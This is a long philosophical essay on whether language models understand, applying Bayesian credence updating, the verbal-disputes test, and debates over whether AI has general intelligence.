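A sceptic might say that a model's mistakes in arithmetic show that it doesn't understand numbers, and later that its correct answers show only that it has had more training. An enthusiast might take every success as a sign of understanding and blame every failure on a badly worded question. Any of these explanations may be right about a particular result, but someone who would have kept the same opinion whatever the result should not present that result as evidence for it. One simple precaution is to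 write down, before the test, what one would believe after a pass and after a fail.

### A ceiling on what success can show

Suppose that the system passes a second exam as informative as the first, and then a third. Ruth's credence rises to 0.656 and then to 0.698. With enough passes, her figures for the ability-based and model-based accounts will get as close to 1 as anyone likes, but the other two figures will not move. Her overall credence therefore approaches

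(0.4 × 1) + (0.3 × 1) + (0.15 × 0.1) + (0.15 × 0.05) = 0.7225

No number of such successes can raise her credence above this ceiling. Her credence also cannot fall below 0.0225, however many exams the system fails.

The ceiling depends on the weights. Ruth's friend Tom agrees with her about every chance and ratio in the table, but he gives a weight of 0.8 to the view that understanding requires experience and 0.1 each to the ability-based and model-based accounts. He starts at 0.12, rises to 0.186 after the first pass and can never get above 0.24. Ruth and Tom were 0.19 apart before the exams, and a long run of successes would leave them 0.48 apart. The gap would grow because they disagree about how much the results matter to understanding, not because either of them is stubborn or misreads the results.

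Ruth would need a different kind of evidence to get past her ceiling. Learning that the system had spent months measuring real objects could raise her figure for the history requirement. A philosophical argument might also change her weights.

### When a new system changes the weights

The exam did not change Ruth's weights, because she thought a pass was equally likely whichever account was right. That assumption is usually sensible, since what understanding consists in does not affect whether a machine gets its algebra right, just as the meaning of "tall" does not affect anybody's height. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, make the same assumption in a model of AI consciousness. They reason that researchers set the weights on rival theories by philosophical argument, not by evidence about a particular system. But they also think researchers might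 reasonably change those weights as evidence and arguments accumulate.

Sometimes a person holds an account together with a prediction about what machines will be able to do. A result can then change the weights, by the rule

P(Tᵢ | E) = P(Tᵢ) × P(E | Tᵢ) / P(E)

Suppose Ruth had thought that if the history requirement was right, nothing could learn real algebra from text, so the system had only a 0.2 chance of passing. A pass would then cut her weight on that requirement from 0.15 to about 0.066 and raise the others slightly. Her overall credence would be 0.596 instead of 0.551. This update is justified only if her prediction follows from the history requirement. Someone could hold that history is part of what understanding is and still expect a machine without the right history to be very good at algebra.

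A new machine can also change how much weight people give to different accounts of understanding, because it gives them a real case to judge. By Goldstein and Stanovsky's definition of functional understanding, the best chess programs understand chess. Someone who finds this absurd has a reason to give ability-based accounts less weight. But they would be using one intuition twice if they lowered that weight because chatbots obviously don't understand anything, and then cited the low weight as a reason to think that chatbots don't understand.

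### Results that people already expected

An expected success cannot raise a credence much. P(E | U) is never more than 1, so

P(U | E) ≤ P(U) / P(E)

If Ruth had been 95% sure that the system would pass, a pass could have raised her credence from 0.3125 to 0.329 at most. A fail could still have lowered it a great deal. If a fail would have lowered it to 0.05, a pass would have raised it to only 0.326.

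This explains why two reasonable people might react differently to the same record. Anyone who believed Epoch AI's early suggestion that some FrontierMath Tier 4 problems might resist AI for decades had reason to change their mind considerably when Astra solved almost the whole set. Someone who had followed the rising scores of earlier models and expected them to keep rising should have changed their mind less, because they had already taken much of the evidence into account. Surprise alone doesn't show that a model understands more mathematics than people had thought, because someone amazed by Astra's score could instead conclude that such problems take less understanding than they had thought.

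The philosopher Clark Glymour raised a stricter version of this difficulty, the problem of old evidence, in 1980. Under Bayes' rule, a fact that a scientist is already certain of can't change any of her credences. Yet astronomers had known about the oddity in Mercury's orbit for more than fifty years when Einstein explained it in 1915, and physicists still took it as strong support for his theory, as surely they should have. One answer is to ask how probable the orbit would have seemed to someone who hadn't known about it. Another is that physicists did learn something new in 1915, namely that Einstein's theory implied the orbit.

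Old evidence matters for language models because people often propose explanations for abilities that are already well known. Suppose a researcher suggests that models make verbs agree with their subjects because they represent phrase structure. The agreement was already known, but the discovery that this hypothesis accounts for it, including in sentences unlike the training text, may be new and may support the hypothesis. The support is weaker if the researcher adjusted the hypothesis until it fitted.

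### Counting one success several times

Wittgenstein imagined a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to assure himself that what it says is true. An observer may make a similar mistake by treating a new model's records on a dozen benchmarks as a dozen independent pieces of evidence. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes many leaderboards as relying on the naive assumption that each benchmark measures a distinct ability, unrelated to the others.

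Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) finds that a single dimension accounts for 79.4% of the variation in the scores of leading models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds 75% across ten benchmarks and 156 models, and concludes that many benchmarks measure the same thing. A person who knows a few of a model's scores can therefore roughly predict the rest, so a new score that matches the prediction should change their beliefs about the model only slightly.

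Treating related results as independent can move a belief too far. Suppose Ruth considers only the ability-based account and starts at even odds, and the system passes two exams, each with a ratio of 9. If the exams are independent tests, her odds go to 81 to 1, which is a credence of 0.988. If the second exam is the first with the names changed, any system that passed one would pass the other, so the second pass has a ratio of 1 and she should stay at 0.9. In an intermediate case, among systems that have already passed the first exam, perhaps 90% of those that understand algebra would pass the second, along with 60% of those that don't. The second pass then has a ratio of 1.5, which takes her to 0.931.

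A correlation between two benchmarks does not by itself show that someone who cites both is counting the same evidence twice. Two good thermometers agree because both respond to the temperature, and reading both is still useful in case one is faulty. Two benchmarks might similarly agree because both respond to understanding. Double counting becomes a problem when something else raises scores on both, such as similar practice questions or a common shortcut. We can't tell which explanation is right just from finding that one dimension accounts for most of the variation in scores.

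Benchmark scores do not all rise and fall together. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds one dominant dimension in the scores, but also a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding benchmark and a hard test of general knowledge. Some of its correlations may come from as few as five models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that one number predicts most of a model's scores fairly well. It also describes a second pattern, strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, which is common in Anthropic's models and which an earlier analysis called "Claudiness". Success at both coding and general knowledge is therefore better evidence of broad understanding than success on two coding tests, but the knowledge test may add hardly anything to a claim about programming alone.

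### Credences near 0 and 1

Someone whose credence is 0.001 will rise only to 0.009 after a result with a likelihood ratio of 9, and would need four independent results of this strength to pass 0.5. Someone at 0.99 is similarly hard to move in the other direction, since a failure that divides their odds by 9 leaves them at 0.917. Moving this little may be reasonable for someone who had strong evidence to begin with.

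No evidence can raise a credence of exactly 0, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley recommended avoiding credences of 0 and 1 except in matters of logic. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken.

New results cannot change a person's belief in two cases. In the first, the person gives zero probability to any machine having the right abilities or the right model, which seems rash when machines keep changing. In the second, the person puts all their weight on an account of understanding that performance does not bear on. They need not be wrong about machines, but they are claiming certainty about a question on which philosophers have disagreed for decades. Tom's 0.8 leaves him a little room to change his mind.

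### Learning that an argument is bad

Bayes' rule describes an ideal reasoner who has already worked out everything that follows from their beliefs. Real people haven't, so they can have good reason to change a credence without learning any new fact about a machine.

Suppose Ruth gave the experience requirement a weight of 0.15 largely because of one argument, and a friend shows her that the argument assumes its conclusion. She cuts the weight to 0.05 and shares the rest among the other accounts in proportion. Her overall pre-exam credence rises only from 0.3125 to about 0.343. But her ceiling rises from 0.7225 to about 0.80, so the change in weights could affect her credence much more after a long run of successes than it does now.

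A bad argument may also affect someone's view of the machine rather than their weights. Suppose a man gave only a 0.1 chance that a language model had the right internal model of algebra, on the grounds that it merely predicts tokens. He then learns about the redescription fallacy and sees that the training objective does not determine what the network learned to do. This removes a reason for doubt but gives him no new reason for belief, so he should return to whatever credence his other reasons support, which might be 0.3 or might still be 0.1.

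People often notice the flaw in an argument because a machine has just done something the argument ruled out. They may then raise their confidence in machine understanding once for the machine's success and again for the argument's failure, even though the success was their only reason for rejecting the argument. Raising it twice is justified only if they could have found the flaw without the machine.

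### An attempt to weigh rival theories

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has tried a calculation like Ruth's with estimates from real experts, and wanted to be able to update it as new capabilities appeared. Its Digital Consciousness Model is about subjective experience, so the results bear on understanding only if understanding requires experience. The model is still useful here because it involves the same two uncertainties.

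*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that uses thirteen "stances" on consciousness in place of Ruth's four accounts. Some are scientific theories. Global workspace theory, for example, associates consciousness with a central store that makes selected information available to many specialised processes. Others are informal, such as the view that a system is probably conscious if interacting with it feels like interacting with a person.

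The evidence consists of 206 indicators, ranging from whether a system is made of carbon-based molecules to how well it solves the ARC visual puzzles. Experts estimate the probability that the system has each one. The indicators are evidence for twenty broader features, such as intelligence and self-modelling, and each stance specifies how strongly each relevant feature counts. A feature's presence and absence can count very differently. If a feature strongly supports consciousness but most unconscious systems also have it, finding it multiplies the odds of consciousness by only about 1.1, while finding it missing multiplies them by about 0.14.

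Each system started with a credence of 1/6 under every stance. With the stances weighted equally, the typical result after the evidence was 0.85 for humans, 0.47 for chickens, 0.08 for language models of 2024 and 0.006 for ELIZA. Thirteen experts on consciousness then rated how plausible the stances were. Weighting the stances by these ratings hardly changed the results.

Shiller and colleagues warn against concluding that the language models had an 8% chance of being conscious. That figure depends on a starting probability of 1/6, which they chose partly because it makes the differences between systems easy to see. A different starting point gives different answers; starting at 0.5, for example, raises the probability that humans are conscious to 0.95. The researchers are more confident in the ranking of the systems, which stayed the same for every starting point they tried, and in the direction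 of the evidence. For the language models, the overall likelihood ratio was about 0.43, so the evidence cut the odds of consciousness by somewhat more than half, which counts against consciousness but not overwhelmingly.

The average also combines widely different results. The language models scored 0.57 under the stance based on cognitive complexity, but only 0.02 under the one based on similarity to living organisms. Any weighted average of the stances' results must lie between the lowest and the highest.

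The data were limited. Sixteen experts assessed the language models, but only six answered every question. Two experts assessed chickens, and the researchers supplied the answers for humans and ELIZA themselves. Their model also treats indicators as independent once the feature behind them is known, which Shiller and colleagues admit is unrealistic, since many capabilities have a common cause. They think grouping related indicators under shared features only partly prevents double counting. The right theory may also not be among the thirteen in the model.

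The calculation does not change the weights in response to evidence, but Shiller and colleagues describe a case in which people should change them. If a stance gives humans a low score, the stance may be wrong. Suppose a version of global workspace theory requires a certain architecture, and experts doubt that human brains have it. Since people are certainly conscious, this is a reason to doubt that version of the theory. Similarly, if an account of understanding implied that good mathematicians do not understand mathematics, that would be a reason to doubt the account.

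Weights can matter a great deal, although the experts' weights made little difference in this model. Chandaria and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up, optimistic assessment of current language models. Their model has five levels at which consciousness might depend on how a system is organised, from its outward behaviour to an organism's interactions with its environment. With 40% of the weight on behaviour and 40% on computation, the assessment gave a credence in consciousness of 0.793. With 40% on each of the two levels that concern organisms, it gave 0.099. The change in weights did not affect the figures for a healthy adult human (1.000) or a thermostat (0.000), because the human had every indicator at every level and the thermostat had almost none. Language models have many of the relevant properties at some levels and few at others, so a person's choice of theory largely determines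 the credence they reach.

A sceptical assessment of the same language models gave less than 0.01 with either set of weights. Chandaria and colleagues think interpretability research could in principle narrow the gap between the optimist and the sceptic, because they disagree about what happens inside the models. Such findings alone would not be enough to determine how much weight to give each level.

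## Whether the disagreement is about the word

Suppose Ruth finds out everything there is to know about a system. It can do any algebra that a good mathematician can, and its internal model of algebra is sound. But it lacks the history that some philosophers require, and it has no experiences. Her figure is now 1 under each of the first two accounts in her table and 0 under the other two, so her formula gives

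P(U) = (0.4 × 1) + (0.3 × 1) + (0.15 × 0) + (0.15 × 0) = 0.7

Suppose someone has nothing left to learn about a system but is only 70% confident that it understands algebra. Her remaining doubt may be about what understanding is, if there is a fact about that which she doesn't know. Or she may know all the facts and just not have decided how to use the word "understand".

### Banning the word

*Verbal Disputes* (2011), by the philosopher David Chalmers, offers a way to tell these apart. It begins with William James's story of a man who walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves too, always keeping the trunk between them. The dispute is over whether the man goes round the squirrel. He passes to the north, east, south and west of it, but he never gets behind it. People who agree on all this can only be arguing about what "go round" means. Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it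 arises wholly because the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression.

His test is to ban the expression and have the parties look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about. Settling that sentence either way must be enough to lead reasonable parties to agree on the original question. If they find such a sentence, at least part of their dispute was about something other than the word. If they can't, the dispute was probably verbal.

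Suppose a reference letter praises a colleague only for always being on time. *Agentic Large Language Models* uses a similar remark as an example of a hint from which language models correctly infer that the writer may not think much of the colleague. Maya says that a model which drew this conclusion understood the letter, and Joel disagrees. A friend asks them to explain what they disagree about without using "understand" or synonyms such as "comprehend" and "grasp".

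Joel might say that the model was exposed to this hint many times and would miss an unfamiliar one, such as a restaurant review that praises only the parking. Maya thinks it would pick up that hint too. They would still disagree about this under the ban, and they can test it by making up new hints. Joel might also say that the model reacts to the phrase without representing anything about the writer's opinion. The ban wouldn't resolve that disagreement either, but interpretability researchers could look for such a representation.

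Or Joel might say that the model experiences nothing when it reads the letter. If Maya thinks it experiences something, this is also a real disagreement, but if the friend bans "experience" as well, Joel and Maya can say only that there is or isn't "something it is like" to be the model, which is the same claim in other words. Chalmers discusses a similar dispute about whether mice are conscious. He thinks the disagreement is real rather than verbal, but that the parties have run out of more basic words for it. He calls such disputes "bedrock".

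Suppose Maya and Joel come to agree that the model handles new hints, represents the writer's opinion, learned to do so from text that people wrote, and experiences nothing. Joel still insists that it doesn't understand the letter. Chalmers suggests replacing the disputed word with numbered ones. Let "understand₁" mean representing what a writer implies and using it correctly in new cases, and let "understand₂" mean doing this with conscious experience. Maya and Joel agree that the model understands₁ the letter but does not understand₂ it. Joel can say that only understanding₂ is *really* understanding, but it is hard to see what this adds beyond a claim about what the English word "understand" means.

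If Joel then says that nobody should let a model without understanding₂ sort job applications, he and Maya may have found another real disagreement, about what people should do. They can now discuss whether experience makes any difference to how well or fairly a model sorts applications.

People can also agree only in their choice of words. Two engineers might both say that a model understands an insulting letter, one meaning that it scores well on tests of recognizing hints and the other that it feels the insult. Their disagreement would probably emerge if someone asked whether it was cruel to make the model read such letters all day.

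### How much of the real debate is verbal

Goldstein and Stanovsky claim that people who disagree about whether language models understand text define understanding differently. If that were their only difference, the dispute should be declared over, as Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, says of merely verbal disputes. But the two sides have also disagreed about what the models would be able to do. Bender and Koller, for example, thought that a system trained only on text could not help someone fend off a bear, and whether they were right doesn't depend on how understanding is defined.

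*(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* points out that anyone who calls a philosophical debate merely verbal has a heavy burden of proof, because the charge implies that careful people are arguing about nothing. The debate about machine understanding seems partly verbal, and how much of it is verbal depends on which two people are arguing.

Queloz and Beckmann describe "indifferentists", who dismiss the question of AI understanding as idle so long as the models produce the outputs people want. This attitude would be reasonable towards what was left of Maya and Joel's dispute at the end, but not towards their first disagreement, which was about whether the model would keep producing good outputs when the hints were new.

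### Several kinds of understanding

Pluralists hold that there are several kinds of understanding and that anyone who makes a claim about a machine's understanding should say which kind they mean. Their main evidence is how people use the word. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) accuses critics of language models of wrongly assuming that understanding is a single thing. It gives the example of the word "door". In some situations, we might say that someone understands the word if they use it correctly in an essay. But if somebody carrying a heavy object looks at you and calls out "door!", replying "yes, it is" seems to miss the point.

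Chalmers thinks pluralism should be the default for most philosophical terms. People want a concept to do several jobs, and different properties usually do different jobs best. He therefore recommends asking which property can do a particular job, instead of asking what understanding, knowledge or free will really is.

The philosopher P. D. Magnus takes a similar view of intelligence in *Turing cycles* (2026). Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin and two co-authors had argued in *Nature* that current AI already has general intelligence. Magnus thinks some details of their argument are wrong, but he objects more to the question itself. He says the history of intelligence testing shows how tempting it is to treat intelligence as one thing, when human-level intelligence is really "a tangle of related things". So current AI may have general intelligence in one sense but not in another.

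Magnus's objection seems sound for intelligence, even though *One Capability or Many?* found that a single dimension accounts for most of the variation in leading models' benchmark scores. Different things can vary together, as height and weight do. The objection also applies to understanding, at least where a machine can have one kind without another. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the kinds found in machines differ from ours. Language models, it says, contain structures that work like parts of human understanding, but these are spread over a "motley mix of mechanisms". It concludes that researchers need finer distinctions between varieties of understanding.

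But "yes in a sense" is unhelpful unless the pluralist names the sense. Without that, the answer can never be wrong, because almost any system understands almost anything in some sense. LOOK-UP, the table of measured falls, for example, understands falling objects if the sense is loose enough.

### Choosing a concept for a purpose

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one that serves some purpose. Zoologists did this with "fish." In a passage from *Moby-Dick* that Chalmers quotes, the narrator, Ishmael, knows that whales have lungs and warm blood, and calls them fish anyway. Zoologists who exclude whales use a different concept because it is more useful for biology, not because they know a fact about whales that Ishmael missed.

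Someone who favours explication would choose a concept of understanding in the same way. *Is the Pope Catholic?* (2023), for example, studies whether language models understand hints like the one in the reference letter. It adopts a definition based on Turing's test, mainly because researchers need a fairly precise criterion before they can measure anything. This is a good reason to use the definition in an experiment but a poor one for telling the public that models understand hints, since most readers will take the word in its everyday sense.

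Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, defend a related view based on philosophical pragmatism. They complain that critics who deny models "real" understanding seldom explain what it is. We can't observe such mental states in other people either. When we see somebody running towards a bus stop, we suppose that they want to catch the bus, because this lets us predict, without knowing anything about their neurons, that they will wave to the driver. Van Dijk and colleagues argue that attributing understanding to a language model is likewise justified by its usefulness. For example, a user who thinks the system is confusing two things knows how to reword the question. For other purposes, such as landing a rover on Mars, physics is more useful.

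On this view, a scientist may have good reason not to say that a model understands a letter, even if an office worker has good reason to say it. Scientists want a description to do more than support everyday predictions. They also want it to be simple, to cover many cases and to fit with other theories, such as those that link mental states to brain activity.

The pragmatic view explains well why people talk about chatbots as they do, but it does not settle the factual questions. Attributing understanding to a model helps a user predict what it will do only if the model behaves as that implies, including in new cases. The attribution can also be useful by giving comfort, even if it doesn't help with prediction. Van Dijk and colleagues mention chatbots that imitate dead relatives and may console people. A grieving daughter might be comforted by believing that such a chatbot understands her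 and still be badly misled about what it will say next.

### One kind that matters

Realists think one kind of understanding is the real thing and the others are substitutes for it. They can compare it with gold. People have often mistaken iron pyrite, which is yellow and shiny, for gold, but it never was gold, however they used the word. People could recognise gold long before anyone knew about atomic numbers, and they could have been wrong about what made it gold.

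A realist who favours a model-based account can say that something similar holds for understanding. Queloz and Beckmann note that failing to control, diagnose or predict a thing, or to work out what would have happened if it had been different, counts against understanding it more broadly. If these were four separate abilities, it would be puzzling that we treat failure at one as a reason to doubt the others. The realist can explain this by saying that in people, all four usually come from the same internal model. On this view, understanding consists in having the model, and the abilities are evidence of it.

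This is the best argument for realism that doesn't appeal to experience, but it depends on how minds work. If the abilities come from separate mechanisms in language models, a realist can say that the models lack real understanding, but a pluralist can reply that understanding was never a single thing. Chalmers allows that one property may sometimes do every job better than its rivals. Whether one does so for understanding is partly a question for psychologists and interpretability researchers.

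Other realists appeal to experience. They can point to Searle, who knew from his own case which stories he understood, or to the "tickle" example that Mitchell and Krakauer attribute to sceptics. Someone persuaded by these examples may think that reliable answers only resemble understanding.

Such a realist could also claim that "understand" is itself a bedrock term, and that Joel was therefore still making a real claim at the end even though he couldn't put it in other words. Chalmers warns that this move is rarely plausible. Two people who agree on everything else about a vehicle but not on whether it is a car are surely arguing about the word "car". Many philosophers find they can imagine two systems with the same abilities, workings and history, only one of which feels anything. It is much harder to imagine two systems that also match in experience, only one of which understands algebra.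 This is a good reason to think "understand" isn't bedrock, even if "conscious" is.

### What Ruth's weights mean

For a realist, Ruth's weight of 0.4 on the ability-based account is an ordinary credence. Either that account correctly describes what understanding is or it doesn't, and she thinks there is a 40% chance that it does. Her final 0.7 also makes sense, because she knows everything about the system but not what understanding is, and a good philosophical argument could change her mind.

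A pluralist would tell her to report her figures for the four accounts separately, and to say which kind of understanding each is about, instead of averaging them. On this view, her combined figure of 0.551 after the first exam doesn't answer any question worth asking. If she wants to keep the weights, she could treat them as guesses about what people mean. A weight of 0.4 would then be the chance that someone who asks whether the system understands algebra is asking about its abilities, and her 0.7 would be the chance that the right answer to that question is yes.

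Someone who favours explication would treat the weights as a choice. If Ruth wants a system to check her children's homework, she might put all the weight on ability and report 0.9 after the pass. If she is studying how mathematical thought works, she might put it all on the internal model and report 0.5625. She could divide the weight between purposes, but the result would be more like a university's score in a league table than a probability. She could also change the weights whenever her purpose changed, without learning anything new. A follower of van Dijk and colleagues would say much the same, with the weights depending on who is using the word and for what purpose.

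The ceiling on Ruth's credence also depends on whether she is a realist or a pluralist. For a realist, it reflects a lasting doubt about whether exams test the right thing. A pluralist has no overall ceiling, because she becomes almost certain that the system has two kinds of understanding and learns nothing about the other two.

### When the word still matters

Chalmers lists cases in which people can't just set a verbal dispute aside. A court may have to decide what counts as murder under the law, and someone who has made a promise may need to know what would fulfil it. Words such as "torture" also affect how people treat an act, even if a philosopher distinguishes several senses of the word. "Understand" has this kind of influence because people use it to decide whom to trust.

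Chen and colleagues imagine an AI psychiatrist with the power to prescribe drugs for anxiety. People might agree on everything it does and still disagree about whether to allow it, because they disagree about whether it understands anxiety. If a law said that only a system that understands its patients may prescribe, somebody would have to define "understands". A better law would leave the word out and state which errors the system must avoid and who must check its decisions. Legislators who thought that a psychiatrist must know what anxiety feels like would then have to say so and defend that view.

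The word "understands" can mislead even when a claim is true in the sense the speaker intends. The philosopher Cheryl Chen says in the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025) that when a person says "It's raining", we assume they know about weather and have felt rain on their skin. The bar exam relies on similar assumptions. Chen and colleagues note that GPT-4 could score in the top 10% but had no legal experience and might lack the general ability that the exam reveals in people. A client told that GPT-4 "understands the law" would probably expect it to have both.

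Disputes about credit often continue even when people stop using the word "credit". Two mathematicians could agree on which steps of a proof came from Claude and which from Levent Alpöge, and still disagree about whether Claude deserves any of the credit. They would be arguing about what credit is for. It is hard to see why a model should get any if credit is a reward that encourages people to do more mathematics, but leaving the model out would be a mistake if credit is a record of where the ideas came from.

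Responsibility is further removed from understanding. In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that being answerable for a statement is a social position, not an ability. Someone in that position can be challenged and punished, and bears the consequences of losing others' trust. No benchmark could detect this, so a more capable model is no more answerable than a weaker one, though Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI system this standing. This seems right about responsibility, but it does not show that models fail to understand. A castaway can understand the tides even though nobody can challenge or punish them. It would also be a mistake to infer responsibility from understanding, as a hospital would if it blamed its software for a wrong prescription on the grounds that the software understood medicine.

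## Why the same behaviour may be weaker evidence in a machine

Suppose a pupil and a language model pass the same algebra exam with identical answers. Someone could use "understands" in the same sense for both and still think the pupil's answers were better evidence of understanding. They might be prejudiced against machines, or they might know something about the model that makes its answers easier to explain without assuming that it understands algebra.

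### The argument from fairness

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes and argue that we should judge machines by the standard we apply to one another. In the central passage, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they point out that nobody looks inside another person's head to check that they understand. We judge people by how they behave, talk and solve problems. No single test is decisive, but evidence accumulates, and Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that the same applies to machines.

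The comment defines general intelligence as strong performance across many fields, such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning. A pocket calculator doesn't qualify because it lacks breadth. Erika Johnson describes the comment's three tiers of evidence in an article for the University of California, San Diego. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. The comment claims that leading models had reached the first two tiers, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

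For the lowest tier, Johnson reports that in March 2025 other researchers at the university ran a Turing test in which interrogators judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, much more often than they judged the actual people to be human. If the interrogators had been unable to tell the difference, the two rates would have been about the same. GPT-4.5 apparently fitted their idea of a person better than people did, which is impressive but may reflect an ability to seem human more than general competence.

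The comment's argument is an inference to the best explanation, which one can set out in four steps:

1. When a person performs well across many fields, the best explanation is that they have general intelligence.
2. Leading language models perform about as well across about as many fields.
3. Nothing else we know about the models gives a better explanation of their performance.
4. So the best explanation is that they have general intelligence too.

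*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier argument of this kind from Stevan Harnad. He argues that you could conclude that a lifelong pen-pal had a mind without meeting them, so it would be arbitrary to deny a mind to a pen-pal who wrote equally well just because it turned out to be a machine. This seems right if that is all you find out. But you might also find out that engineers had trained the machine on millions of other people's letters, and it isn't arbitrary to take that into account. Most replies to the comment dispute the third step in a similar way.

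### From intelligence to understanding

The comment's conclusion is about general intelligence, although its passage on other people's heads mentions understanding. Someone can have one without the other, since a brilliant physicist may understand no Portuguese. Inferring one from the other therefore requires an account of what understanding is.

On an ability-based account, a system that performs well on a subject thereby understands it to some degree. The comment also calls intelligence a functional property that different materials could have. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the comment's claim to functionalism, the theory that what makes something a mental state is the job it does rather than what it is made of. But functionalism alone does not justify inferring understanding from behaviour, because the jobs it refers to include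 those done by states inside the system.

Someone with a model-based account will therefore want to know whether the system contains a model of its subject. By the comment's definition, a system has a world model if it can work out how things would go in a different situation. Ali Hasan points out in the discussion at Daily Nous that this conflicts with Searle's argument without addressing it. The definition is also very generous. LOOK-UP can give the distance an object would have fallen in three seconds instead of two, as long as both times are in its table. A supporter of a model-based account could accept everything the comment claims about intelligence and still doubt that the AI models understand much.

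### Imitation fruit

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also writing at Daily Nous, denies that it is biased to treat people and machines differently. He says that we attribute intelligence to others when we have good reason to think they are doing something like what we do, and not merely producing the same output. Knowing that an answer came from a person with an ordinary human brain, and no phone to consult, is part of that reason. (Like Block, he uses an enormous look-up table to show that output alone doesn't guarantee intelligence.)

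Maudlin compares this with shopping. A glance is usually enough to tell that an orange at the grocer's grew on a tree. But a shopper who learns that some of the fruit on the shelf may be imitation should stop relying on a glance.

Suppose, using invented figures, that every real orange looks like an orange, and that in an ordinary shop one in 1,000 of the things that never grew on a tree, such as tins and soap, does too. The likelihood ratio for looking like an orange is then 1 / 0.001 = 1,000. In a shop full of imitations, where half of those things look like oranges, the same appearance is much weaker evidence, with a ratio of only 1 / 0.5 = 2.

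Maudlin is therefore right that the same behaviour need not be equally strong evidence of understanding in a pupil and a model. Fairness requires us to ask, for both, how probable the answers would be without understanding. A pupil's answers are also weaker evidence if the pupil could have looked them up on a hidden phone.

The comment points out that the physicist Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and that this did not diminish his intelligence. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that intelligence requires a body that moves. But Hawking's readers also knew that he had learned physics in the usual way, and they have no similar knowledge about a language model.

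Maudlin would find the inference from behaviour more plausible for a silicon-based alien than for the models, because the alien would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did, whereas engineers built the models. I suspect evolution matters less here than whether the system had examples of the behaviour to copy.

We would have reason for some of the same suspicion about an alien that had studied recordings of human conversation for years to pass as one of us, but less about a program that had learned chess only by playing against itself.

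When another reader asked whether performance alone could ever persuade him, Maudlin said no. His comparison doesn't support so strong a claim. A ratio of 2 is still above 1, so it still provides some evidence. A suspicious shopper can also squeeze or smell the orange, and an imitation made to fool the eye may fail both tests.

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, gives an example of different processes producing similar output. Language models and people rated the reliability of news sources, and their final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to give confident ratings even when told the evidence was uncertain. This is good reason to think the models were judging differently. However, the researchers found this difference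 by observing more behaviour, since confidence is also behaviour.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues claim that similar behaviour alone is no evidence about whether the processes behind it support judgement or reliable generalisation. They cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs that had people in them, including photographs they had never seen. The pigeons presumably couldn't reason about people. But their success with new photographs shows that they hadn't just memorised the old ones, so their behaviour was some evidence about the process behind it.

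### Knowing how the machine works

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, objects that the comment treats both people and models as black boxes, when only people are. Nobody fully understands how the human mind produces behaviour, and we have no alternative to intelligence as an explanation. But engineers designed the models and know that they work by statistical optimisation of token prediction. Vannacci thinks this mechanism sufficiently explains what the models do. On this view, establishing that a machine had general intelligence would require showing that its known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour.

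Leon Bergen and the comment's three other authors can reply that engineers know how they trained the models but not what the models learned. Bergen told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". Vannacci accepts that it is hard to retrace the steps behind a particular output. But we need to know those steps, because knowing that a network predicts tokens does not tell us whether it gets its answers about falling objects as LOOK-UP does or as EQUATION does.

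Vannacci says that general intelligence in a machine is possible in principle, but his standard seems impossible to meet, because some mechanism fully accounts for whatever a machine does. EQUATION's formula fully explains its answers, and on a model-based account, its understanding consists in using that formula. Similarly, if neuroscientists traced every step by which a mathematician's brain produced a proof, few people would conclude that she hadn't understood it. Vannacci could answer that people are a special case, because our concept of intelligence comes from them. But then the models' unlikeness to people counts against them, as Maudlin argued, rather than our knowledge of their mechanism.

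### Saying what intelligence is before looking for it

Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, objects that the comment tries to detect intelligence without adequately defining it. Defining it as the ability to do "cognitive" tasks is circular if a cognitive task is one that takes intelligence. The definition is also too broad to separate intelligence from a good imitation, just as a miner who defines gold as a yellow metal can't use that definition to prove that he hasn't found pyrite. Feser says that skill at mathematics or language results from intelligence but isn't intelligence itself. He thinks intelligence is the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another.

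The comment answers part of this by saying that "we recognize paradigm cases without needing exact boundaries" (quoted in Daily Nous). Goldsmiths could likewise tell gold from pyrite without an exact definition, because gold is softer and heavier. But they worked out those tests on samples they already knew to be gold or something else. Our tests of intelligence come from experience with people, and the two sides disagree about whether the tests also work on machines.

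Feser also denies that the dispute is about which explanation is best. We know that the stage magicians Penn and Teller only simulate magic because we know they use sleight of hand and illusion, which could only ever produce an imitation. We don't need to weigh simulation against real magic as rival explanations. Feser thinks computers likewise can only imitate understanding, because their algorithms respond to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning.

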